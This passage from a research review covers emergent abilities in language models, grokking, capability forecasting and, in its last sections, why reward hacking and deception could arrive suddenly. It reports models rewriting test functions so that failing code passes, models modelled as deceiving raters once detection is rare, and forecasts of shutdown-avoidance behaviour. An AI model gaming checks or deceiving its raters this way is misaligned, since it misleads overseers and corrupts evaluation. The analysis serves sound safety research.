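Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of sharpness in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size they had ten training runs with different random seeds, which set the initial values of the parameters. After early training, the checkpoints are 1,000 updates apart, which is about 2 billion tokens, or 0.7 percent of a run.

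Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token. In the copying test, the prompt gave a sequence ending in 9 and then repeated it without the 9, which the model had to supply. The researchers counted the ability as present from the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the model's most likely choice. That criterion is a threshold, but they also tracked the probability of the correct token, which is continuous. That probability stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

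Models of the same size learned to copy at very different times in different training runs. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to copy, but some runs of smaller models never did. Larger models learned sooner on average. The same general pattern appeared on three other tests: finishing a word that had occurred earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and naming the right person in a sentence about two people.

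Early progress can still be hard to see when probability is plotted on a linear scale. If the loss on a token falls from 6.9 to 4.6, its probability rises only from 0.001 to 0.01. But a jump from a very low probability to a high one also requires a large fall in loss, and here that fall took at most 1,000 of 143,000 updates. It may have been gradual within those updates.

#### What changed inside the models

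A transformer contains many attention heads, components that let the processing of one token draw on earlier tokens. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much it draws on each one. Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint without an ability to the first checkpoint with it:

1. They ran the same prompt through both checkpoints.
2. They copied the attention pattern of one head from the later checkpoint into the earlier one and left the rest of the earlier model alone.
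3. They measured how much this raised the probability of the correct token, and repeated the process for every head.
4. They copied the patterns of the 16 most helpful heads together.

The last step recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. More than one head was responsible. Copying, for example, needed one head that attended to the previous token and another that attended to the item to be copied.

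The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of the other machinery for the task, even though it still gave the right answer a very low probability. This is a kind of hidden progress, but the researchers needed the later checkpoint to detect it.

They also trained small transformers on artificial tasks to find out why attention patterns might form suddenly. In one task, each output bit depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits, out of 16, was odd or even. The loss stayed flat for long stretches between sharp drops. In the drop they examined closely, the network had found the right inputs for one output bit. The task offers little partial reward, because a network that uses only two of the three bits can do no better than guess. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the correct pattern, the network learned smoothly and almost at once.

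Longer inputs made the plateaus longer. In another task, each cell in a row depended on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 training updates, but models encouraged to use the correct attention pattern started improving after about 100.

The language-model results look sharper because they come from single prompts. Scores on different prompts for the same task jumped at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. Still, the prompts relied on some of the same attention heads. For copying in the 410-million-parameter models, the most helpful heads for two prompts overlapped by 23 percent on average, compared with about 5 percent for heads chosen at random.

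### Two groups at the same size

Most scaling curves show one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, changing only the random seed. In their main experiment, they trained 200 models per size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly failed on the longer sums and one that did well. An average can hide this split. If half the runs score 0 and half score 100 percent, the average is 50 percent even though no model is right half the time.

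As the models grew, the share of successful runs generally rose gradually, and so did the accuracy of those runs, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trains one model per size is likely to get results close to the most common ones, and so to see a sudden breakthrough. Another series of runs with the same data and settings can improve in a nearly straight line.

The runs also formed two groups under a continuous score, so exact-match scoring did not create the groups. For this score, Zhao and colleagues took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over all the answers. It is a natural counterpart to exact match, since one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong.

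To test real language models, they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this with 80 seeds.

| Model | Share of MMLU questions in the training mixture | Accuracy on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 5 percent | Near 0 in most runs |
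| 0.5 billion | 10 percent | Near 0 in one group, 25 percent or more in the other |
| 0.5 billion | Over 20 percent | Around chance or better in every run |
| 1.5 billion | 10 percent | Around chance or better in every run |

Accuracy near zero is worse than guessing, and it meant that the model had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. For the smaller model at 10 percent, the loss on MMLU questions also split into separate groups, which a statistical test confirmed, but the loss on the training text did not. The runs differed mainly in whether they learned the answer format, so the experiment provides little evidence about sudden gains in knowledge. Resetting the top of a trained network also takes less compute than many full pretraining runs, but it is only a substitute for them.

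These results are evidence against both sides of the debate. The runs fell into two separate groups even when measured by a continuous loss, so a smoother metric doesn't always turn the difference between having and lacking a skill into a matter of degree. But the particular size at which a skill appears may be partly luck. The addition experiment did show a minimum size, since no run with fewer than three layers succeeded and some with three did very well. That minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

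A developer who trains one model at each size could easily miss this early stage. If 5 percent of runs at some size learn a skill, a single run has a 95 percent chance of not learning it. The developer would need 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the skill at least once, which is too expensive for anyone to do with a large model.

### Gradual change behind a sudden improvement

In grokking, a network's accuracy jumps suddenly while the network changes gradually inside. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that the jump can come long after the network has memorised its training examples.

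Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens in a network that learns abruptly. They trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 60 + 70 gives 17, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and testing it on the rest. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100 percent. On unseen pairs, it stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data and then rose to nearly 100 percent. The loss on unseen pairs, which is a continuous measure, also stayed high and then fell suddenly.

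The finished network treats addition as rotation. It represents each number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, for several whole numbers k. It combines the angles for a and b into the angle for their sum, and then scores every candidate answer c with a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

When c is correct, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine has its maximum value of 1. For wrong answers, the terms with different values of k largely cancel out. This network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

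Nanda and colleagues then went back through the run and used this knowledge to calculate two new measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss with only the parts of its output that use the five values of k, and it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training pairs without those parts, and it rises as the network comes to depend on rotation instead of memory.

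| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Loss on unseen pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorises the training pairs | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method forms and gradually takes over from memory | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised solution fades away | Falls suddenly |

Weight decay, a part of the training procedure that keeps shrinking the parameters, causes the last stage. The rotation method works with smaller parameters than memorisation, so training eventually removes the memorised solution. The sudden improvement on unseen pairs comes only then, well after the general method has formed.

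This is the best evidence that a sudden change in outputs can have a gradual cause, but the two measures could be calculated only in hindsight, because they depend on the five values of k. The researchers also say that they had no way to predict when the jump would come. The right measure also depends on the type of arithmetic. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that one measure tracks progress on addition and a different one tracks multiplication.

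Whether a network groks also depends on the training setup, not only on the task. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

### How many sudden skills can make a smooth curve

The theory that a smooth overall loss is the sum of many sudden gains in skill comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently useful skills first. They also assume that the share of tokens for which the k-th skill matters follows a power law:

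p_k ∝ 1 / k^(α + 1)

Suppose that each skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it matters. After a model has learned n skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the total share of all the later skills, which is approximately

1 / n^α

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the removable loss is proportional to 1 / N^α. This is the familiar scaling law, even though each skill appears all at once.

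Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083 for the Pythia family. With that value, the thousandth skill would matter for about one token in 22,000, so learning it abruptly would barely change the overall loss.

The researchers built an artificial dataset to check that the mechanism works. It had 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each one, the model had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. During training, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, roughly in order from the most common subtask to the least. The average loss over all subtasks still fell smoothly, following a power law.

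The results were less clear on real text. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens fell in a single sharp drop, but on most it fell at several model sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens depend on many skills, but a truly gradual process would produce the same curves. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

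Later work supports parts of the theory. Baherwani and colleagues found that models abruptly learn to continue a numbered list, one of the skills identified earlier in Pythia. However, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) adds that a jump in performance on a task cannot show whether the model has gained one reusable computation or several partial ones together.

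Averaging over skills may also explain why progress on broad benchmarks looks gradual. The survey describes an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two collections of models, one with 1,186 and one with 4,569. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with model size. Each benchmark mixes many skills, and the models differ in their training data, so individual models could still have learned particular skills suddenly.

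### Which claims survive

Defenders of the metric explanation can reply that the clearest jumps come from small models and narrow tasks. Baherwani and colleagues used single prompts and models with fewer than half a billion parameters, and they say their findings may not extend to larger models or more sophisticated abilities. The grokking network had one layer. Du and colleagues studied the largest models with a smooth score, and their curve bends but does not jump. These results do not show that the jumps reported for GPT-3 and PaLM in 2022 reflected sudden changes in the underlying ability.

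Their other reply is that a gradual quantity may lie behind any jump, as in grokking. This is plausible, but it changes the claim. The original argument was that a better way of scoring the same answers would reveal steady progress. In grokking, better scoring was not enough, and the researchers had to study the network's internals. Training changes a network's parameters in small steps, so some internal quantity will nearly always change gradually, whether or not anyone knows to look for it.

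A jump in accuracy is weak evidence of a jump in learning, as researchers who attribute emergence to the choice of metric argue. But they have not shown that smooth scores remove every jump, and the Pythia and addition experiments are good evidence that some remain.

A narrow skill may still appear within a small part of a training run. The idea of a critical model size has less support, since loss predicts some abilities better than size does and two runs with models of the same size can have opposite results. There is still some evidence of sharp size thresholds under a smooth score. The survey cites experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into web text and found that the validation loss, measured on text held back from training, changed abruptly at a certain model size. Changing the proportion of biographies also produced an abrupt transition, so the threshold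 size depended on the data.

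## Can the arrival of an ability be forecast?

A sharp change can still be predictable. If accuracy follows the formula exp(−L × loss) and the loss falls along a known power law, results from a few small models are enough to calculate where accuracy will rise steeply. Such a forecast needs a quantity that already improves in models too weak to pass the test, and a rule that connects this quantity to later success.

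Forecasting an ability is easier once scores have begun to rise. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's test results from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* notes that OpenAI did not disclose its method, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not predict some abilities. Forecasting is harder when every existing model scores zero or no better than chance. Researchers proposed three main approaches to this problem in 2023 and 2024.

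### Sampling until a rare success appears

An ordinary test gives a score of zero to a model that succeeds once in 50,000 attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures such low success rates by sampling answers to each question until one or two are right, up to a limit of about 100,000. If the r-th correct answer comes on attempt K, the estimated success rate is r / K.

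They then assumed, much as Schaeffer and colleagues had, that the success rate depends on the number of parameters N as follows:

success rate = exp(−c / N^α)

Taking logarithms twice turns this curve into a straight line, which is easy to extend:

ln(−ln(success rate)) = ln c − α ln N

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models ranging from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion to forecast how the largest would perform. Their most accurate method fitted a separate curve to each question, because models improve at different speeds on easy and hard questions.

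| Test | Forecast success rate | Actual success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing short programs, first series | 5.99 percent | 5.99 percent |
| Writing short programs, second series | 4.40 percent | 4.28 percent |
| Working out dates | 0.352 percent | 0.346 percent |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.311 percent | 0.261 percent |

The paper's headline error of 0.05 percent is the best of these four results. The worst forecast was 19 percent too high, which is still good for an ability that an ordinary test would barely detect. But the forecasts covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and, since the training data grew in proportion, about 2.6 times the training compute.

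The method works only if guessing almost never succeeds. For the film test, Hu and colleagues had to remove titles that are common words, such as "it", because a model might produce them by luck. On a multiple-choice test, lucky guesses would hide a small improvement.

Even with very fine resolution, some abilities did not follow the formula. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that require the model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, the success rate increasingly outpaced the straight line. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded within 100,000 attempts, so there were too few points to judge.

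Their proposed explanation is that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that its success depends on whichever works best. Suppose the smallest model has size 1, and two mechanisms have success rates of

exp(−8 / N^0.1) and exp(−40 / N^0.8)

The slowly improving mechanism does better in every model below size 10, and success rises from 0.03 to 0.17 percent over that range. If we extended that trend to size 100, we would forecast 0.6 percent. But at that size the faster mechanism does better, and the actual rate is 37 percent. Hu and colleagues only fitted a curve of this kind to results they already had, so the explanation is tentative. If it is right, measuring small models more precisely would not fix the forecast, because the faster mechanism contributes almost nothing to their success.

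### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced a problem with multiple-choice tests other than lucky guesses across five model families and twelve tests. Schaeffer also led the 2023 paper that attributed many jumps to the choice of metric.

A multiple-choice score comes from several calculations in a row. The model gives the correct option a probability out of everything it could write next. The tester divides this by the total probability of the available options, then marks the answer right if the correct option has the largest share. For each question, the researchers measured how closely the result of each step correlated with training compute. On a science exam called ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct option had a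 correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of the questions. After the division, only 40 percent of the questions had a correlation that high, and accuracy correlated with compute even less.

The later stages also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the three wrong options get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them gets 0.55. A forecaster could therefore predict the probability of the correct option exactly and still get the score wrong. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve this, because the score on each question depends on whether any wrong option is more probable than the correct one.

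The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used in 2023 to make jumps disappear, did not restore predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A metric can therefore remove jumps and still leave the result hard to forecast.

The researchers suggest predicting the probability that a model assigns to every wrong option on every question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, but for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. They leave open whether such forecasts would work.

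### Forecasting from scores on other tests

Training a series of models just to make a forecast is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 public models from 21 families instead. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so the researchers replaced compute with a measure of general ability:

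1. They collected each model's scores on eight standard tests, covering areas such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming.
2. They reduced the eight scores to three numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three numbers accounted for about 97 percent of the variation, and one alone for nearly 80 percent.
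3. They fitted an S-shaped curve linking the three numbers to performance on a harder task.

For most of their forecasts, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2-7B, and tested it on 30 stronger ones. The forecasts were accurate on four tasks from Wei's list of emergent abilities: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Forecasts based on compute were much worse. They published their fitted curves in May 2024, and the forecasts remained accurate when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. They also used the same approach to predict from weaker models' results how well GPT-4 would act as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps.

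These results are strong evidence against the idea that the 2022 jumps were inherently unpredictable. But a curve can be fitted only if at least some of the weaker models score slightly above chance on the task. The forecasts also used the stronger models' scores on the eight standard tests, which are available only after those models have been trained. To forecast before training, a developer would first have to predict those scores from compute. This works well within a single model family, where the main number rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute.

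Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main number is largely a stand-in for model size, and that the method fits the chosen tests too closely. Kearns built an alternative that separates size from ability and allows for errors in the test scores, and it predicted results better on tests not used in the fitting. The original method may therefore be least reliable for an ability unlike those in the standard tests.

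### Training small models on the task

Snell and colleagues tried to bring the threshold forward by finetuning small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. The finetuned models began to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so at an earlier stage, than models that saw only a few examples in a prompt. With more finetuning examples, the threshold came earlier still.

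This gives a way to work backwards. For each amount of finetuning data D, Snell and colleagues modelled performance as flat until the loss falls to a threshold E, and rising in a straight line after that. They described the threshold by

E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C

and estimated k, α and C from many finetuning runs. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should acquire the ability without finetuning.

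They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that scored at or near chance, then tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tests. They then left out the later checkpoints to test how far ahead the formula could forecast. It worked up to 4.3 times the compute of the last checkpoint kept on the MMLU exam, 3.9 times on mathematical word problems, 2.3 times on judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 times on everyday knowledge.

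The compute used to train language models grew about tenfold every 1.2 years, according to a chart of training runs that Kearns reproduces from the research group Epoch AI. At that pace, a 4.3-fold lead in compute equals nine months, and a 1.9-fold lead equals four.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for harder programming problems, on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, succeeded 0.16 percent of the time. They predicted that the ability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this without a larger model trained on the same data. Small errors in loss matter a lot to the forecast, since going from 70 to 325 billion parameters lowers the loss by only 0.15.

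The method needs training examples, and using it to forecast a harmful ability means deliberately teaching that ability to a small model. It may also work less well for agents that have to combine many skills, because finetuning on one task teaches only part of what they need. The researchers do not know whether finetuning speeds up a change already under way or brings out an ability the model already had.

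### Later methods and tests

A newer method gets its early signal from worked solutions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a model unable to solve a problem may still assign high probability to the key steps in a worked solution. The method runs a solution through the model and records measures at each token, such as how highly the model ranked the actual next token and how uncertain its prediction was. It then averages these measures, giving more weight to tokens that are likely to matter, such as rare ones.

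Patel and colleagues used early checkpoints to predict accuracy at up to 18 times the compute, with roughly half the error of existing methods. At the pace in the Epoch AI chart, compute grows 18-fold in about a year and a half. The method needs good solutions to the task. In their comparison of 18 models on hard reasoning tests, stronger AI models wrote these solutions, but a developer forecasting an ability that no AI has would need people to write them.

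In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether forecasts still hold when developers change how they train models. They used results from thousands of public models to estimate a practical ceiling for each amount of pretraining compute, the score that 98 percent of models with that compute fall below. They fitted the ceiling to one period's models and checked it against the next period's, from mid-2024 to early 2025.

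On four of six tests, the share of newer models under the ceiling stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On difficult mathematics, the ceiling kept rising, so newer models exceeded the ceiling estimated from earlier ones with the same compute. Training after pretraining also adds a lot in mathematics, which makes pretraining compute a poor guide. The comparison covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so it tests whether a forecast stays valid over time, not whether it extends to larger models.

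Forecasts based on loss also have a weakness, because loss depends on the text used to measure it. In results that Lourie and colleagues reanalysed in 2025, models trained on one collection of web text answered questions about a passage better than models trained on another when both had the same loss on web text. The order reversed when both had the same loss on computer code.

Models with the same training data and the same loss tend to have the same abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on this more robust pattern in their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, and Du and colleagues also found it. The pattern can hold even when nobody could have predicted which abilities would come with that loss. Lourie and colleagues also warn that small errors grow when researchers extrapolate the loss itself to larger models.

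### Forecasting within a single training run

Aoyama and colleagues' formula for induction heads gives the same answer for every run with the same settings. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict the differences between such runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. All of them learned to continue repeated patterns, taking between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps.

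The precursor was a head that attends to the previous token, which models need before they can form an induction head. Howe's rule raised an alarm when this head passed a fixed strength. Runs with earlier alarms also tended to gain the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15 percent of training.

A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median lead of only 50 steps, so it detected the change as it happened. A high correlation therefore does not guarantee early warning.

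Howe also used the alarms to forecast when the ability would arrive, with a margin of error. Intervals about 300 steps wide contained the true time in all 15 runs held back for testing. These forecasts improved on a constant guess, though guessing about 6,500 steps for every run would never have been wrong by more than 900. Howe then fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new runs. It was right in all 10 runs with a wider model and sparser repetition, and in 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language.

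#### False alarms

A warning system also has to avoid false alarms. Howe tested this with runs in which the ability could not develop, for example because the training text contained no repetition. In the original language, the previous-token head never became strong enough to set off an alarm in these runs.

Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself. The precursor now formed whether or not the ability could follow, so the rule gave false alarms on all ten blocked runs. A stricter rule also required the model to have begun to copy slightly better. It gave no false alarms in either language, and its median lead in the new one was 1,900 steps.

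The fixed lead of 975 steps did not hold under every change either. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters, made the gap between alarm and ability 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant 84 percent of the time it took the ability to appear, so multiplying the time of the alarm by 1.19 gives a better forecast. This rule succeeded on all five runs in a further test.

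This is some of the best evidence that a sharp change can come with usable warning, but it covers one ability in very small models. Researchers had studied induction heads for years and already knew what comes before them, but nobody has identified a precursor for most abilities that cause concern. Public checkpoints from three families of larger models, up to about a billion parameters, show the same order of events but are too far apart to test the timing. Howe also points out that a leading AI developer usually has only one run of its largest model and no blocked runs for measuring false alarms.

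### Forecasting rare behaviour in deployment

A forecast can also cover what the same model will do over more attempts. A developer may test a few thousand queries before release, while users send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting rare failures at up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested.

For each test query, the researchers estimate the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be well above zero even if every response in an ordinary test is harmless. They then take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and extrapolate how the highest probability will grow as the number of queries n increases. Their formula has the same shape as the one Hu and colleagues used for model size:

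highest probability = exp(−k / n^b)

Suppose the most effective of 100 queries works once in 10,000 attempts, and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 1,000. The formula then predicts that the most effective of 100,000 queries will work about 2 percent of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried this on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. They had similar success forecasting whether a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down, although they tested this only with multiple-choice questions.

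A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer can still use the forecast to judge whether to expect a failure in a thousand uses or in a million. The method assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries. That assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model or people find new uses for it.

### The need for a named target

All these methods work only if someone has already named the ability or behaviour and built a way to recognise it. Hu and colleagues could sample 100,000 answers because a program could check each one. Snell and colleagues needed examples to train on, and Patel and colleagues needed solutions. Howe had to know the ability and the part of the network that develops before it. Jones and colleagues had to specify which outputs counted as harmful.

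A developer could meet these conditions for a known exploit, such as overwriting the test that grades a program, by sampling many attempts from a small model, counting how many overwrite the test, and extrapolating. The developer can't do this for an exploit that nobody has thought of, because they wouldn't know what to count.

A broad test does not necessarily help. Hu and colleagues forecast how often a model would write working programs, and they counted a program as working if it passed the tests. If a larger model had found a way to pass without solving the problem, those passes would have counted too. The forecast could then have been accurate about the score without giving any sign that the model had begun to cheat.

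## Why could a way of gaming an objective come within reach all at once?

Cheating can spread quickly, and a forecast that counts it as success then does more harm because people have less time to notice the cheating. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by two other teams, including Pan and colleagues, in which the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

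Four mechanisms could make an exploit strategy take over abruptly. The models below illustrate them with invented numbers and don't describe any particular system. For each mechanism, a gradualist can reply that something measurable builds up before the change.

### Switching between strategies

Suppose a system can do a task in two ways. The honest strategy scores 0.7 on both the proxy and the true objective. The exploit works with probability q, scoring 1 on the proxy when it works and 0 when it fails, and it always scores 0 on the true objective. The exploit's average proxy score is therefore q, so a system that maximises the proxy will switch to it once q passes 0.7.

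| Chance that the exploit works (q) | Better strategy on the proxy | Proxy score | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | Honest | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.69 | Honest | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.71 | Exploit | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.90 | Exploit | 0.90 | 0 |

When q goes from 0.69 to 0.71, the proxy score rises by one point and the true score falls from 0.7 to 0. A phase transition is a capability threshold like this one, where behaviour changes qualitatively and the true score drops sharply. Someone who tracked only the proxy would see the model stop improving and then start again.

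A different metric would not remove this drop. Schaeffer (2023) summarises the metric argument as a claim about fixed model outputs, but in the switching model the outputs change. The true score is also already linear, so there is no all-or-nothing scoring rule to replace with a smoother one. Skalse and colleagues explain that a policy's expected reward is a sum of the rewards for its actions, each weighted by how often the policy takes that action. A system that cheats on a tenth of its tasks has a true score of 0.63, and one that cheats on all of them scores 0.

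The essay *Emergent deception and emergent optimization* applies similar reasoning to a model whose answers people rate from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer gets 6.5 if nobody catches it, and a deceptive answer that someone catches gets 1. If deception works with probability q, its average rating is

6.5q + 1 × (1 − q)

This is higher than 6 only if q is above 91 percent. A model that could fool the raters 90 percent of the time would always be honest, while one that could do it 92 percent of the time would always deceive them.

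A harsher penalty raises the threshold. If raters could give −10 for deception they caught, deceiving them would raise a model's expected score only if they missed it more than 97 percent of the time. This prevents clumsy attempts, which people are most likely to notice, so the first model to deceive the raters would be one they hardly ever catch. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) similarly warn in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that penalising misbehaviour when people catch it can teach a system which kinds go unnoticed.

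#### An example from training

The threshold also depends on the reward from the honest strategy. If that reward were only 0.2, the exploit would be better as soon as it worked more than 20 percent of the time.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, saw a switch of this kind in two small language models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on medium and hard programming problems, with a small reward for a program that compiled and a much larger one for passing every test. The models could rewrite the function that ran the tests, though nothing in the prompt suggested it. Training went through three phases:

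1. In roughly the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little. Their new tests still checked the program, and the program failed them.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems and seldom succeeded.
3. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests. This time they replaced the checks with a line that just printed a message, and successful cheating soon dominated.

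The pattern appeared with all five random seeds. On easier problems, the larger model did not return to cheating, but the smaller one, which solved fewer of them, did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner cheating came back. Both results fit the switching model, in which the threshold falls as the reward from honest solutions falls.

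In the experiment, q rose differently than in the model. The AI models found another way of cheating that worked far more often, rather than slowly getting better at their first version, so a forecast based on the first version's success rate would have been much too low. Still, their failed attempts in the first 10 steps were a clear sign that they would tamper with the tests if they could.

#### The gradualist's reply

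A gradualist can reply that q is measurable well below the threshold, because someone who knows the exploit can ask the model to try it and count the successes. With 100 attempts at q = 0.5, the sampling error is about 5 percentage points, so the test would easily detect the exploit before q reached the threshold. If three successive models succeeded 30, 40 and 50 percent of the time, the tester could expect a switch to the exploit two or three releases later.

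This works well for a known exploit, as long as the model really tries when asked. Watching ordinary behaviour would not be enough, because a system below the threshold would never use the exploit unprompted.

*Emergent deception and emergent optimization* gives another reason to expect a smoother change. An exploit works better on some tasks than on others, so a system can learn to cheat first on the tasks where it works best. Suppose q varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.1. When q averages 0.5, the exploit is worthwhile on about 2 percent of tasks. This rises to 16 percent at an average of 0.6, 50 percent at 0.7 and 84 percent at 0.8. A careful review of 1,000 tasks when q averages 0.5 could find about 20 cases of cheating. The essay still predicts that deception will increase faster than capability.

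### Strength of optimisation

So far, the system has always chosen the strategy with the higher average score. Real training is less exact, and a system will usually use a mixture. A simple formula for the exploit's share of that mixture is

share = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(q − 0.7)))

where b measures how strongly the system favours the higher-scoring strategy.

| q | Share when b = 10 | Share when b = 100 |
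| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12 percent | About 2 in a billion |
| 0.6 | 27 percent | 0.005 percent |
| 0.7 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.8 | 73 percent | 99.995 percent |

At q = 0.5, a weak optimiser cheats in about one attempt out of eight, which anyone who inspects its work should notice. A strong optimiser cheats about once in 500 million attempts, so no practical test would catch it. The share of attempts that involve cheating goes from 10 to 90 percent as q rises by 0.44 for the weak optimiser, but by only 0.044 for the strong one. If q increased by 0.1 with each release, this change would take more than four releases for the weak optimiser and less than one for the strong one.

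This formula comes from a standard learning rule called Hedge, which *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares with ordinary reinforcement learning. Hedge adds up the reward each action would have earned so far, multiplies the total by a step size, and gives each action a share proportional to the exponential of the result. If the step size is fixed, b is the step size times the number of training rounds, so with a step size of 0.1, b is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 1,000. If q stays at 0.5, the exploit is therefore common early in training and almost gone by the end.

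More optimisation can therefore make a model look safer just before it becomes worse. Raising b from 10 to 100 increases the true score from 0.51 to 0.70 at q = 0.6, but lowers it from 0.19 to almost 0 at q = 0.8. A developer who tested stronger optimisation on the current model could get a reassuring result that would not hold for the next one.

#### The gradualist's reply

A developer can look for the early sign by inspecting early checkpoints or training a copy with weaker optimisation. The effect of stronger optimisation on a single model may also be fairly regular. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the true reward either moves in one direction as optimisation gets stronger or changes direction just once. The second case includes the familiar pattern in which the true reward improves up to a "hacking threshold" and then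 declines. This result covers one model at different strengths of optimisation, so it doesn't show what happens when a new model has a higher q.

The early sign also depends on each strategy's share at the start of training, which Hedge sets equal. If the exploit instead started at one attempt in a million, its share at q = 0.5 and b = 10 would be about one in 7 million, and the weak optimiser would give no useful sign either.

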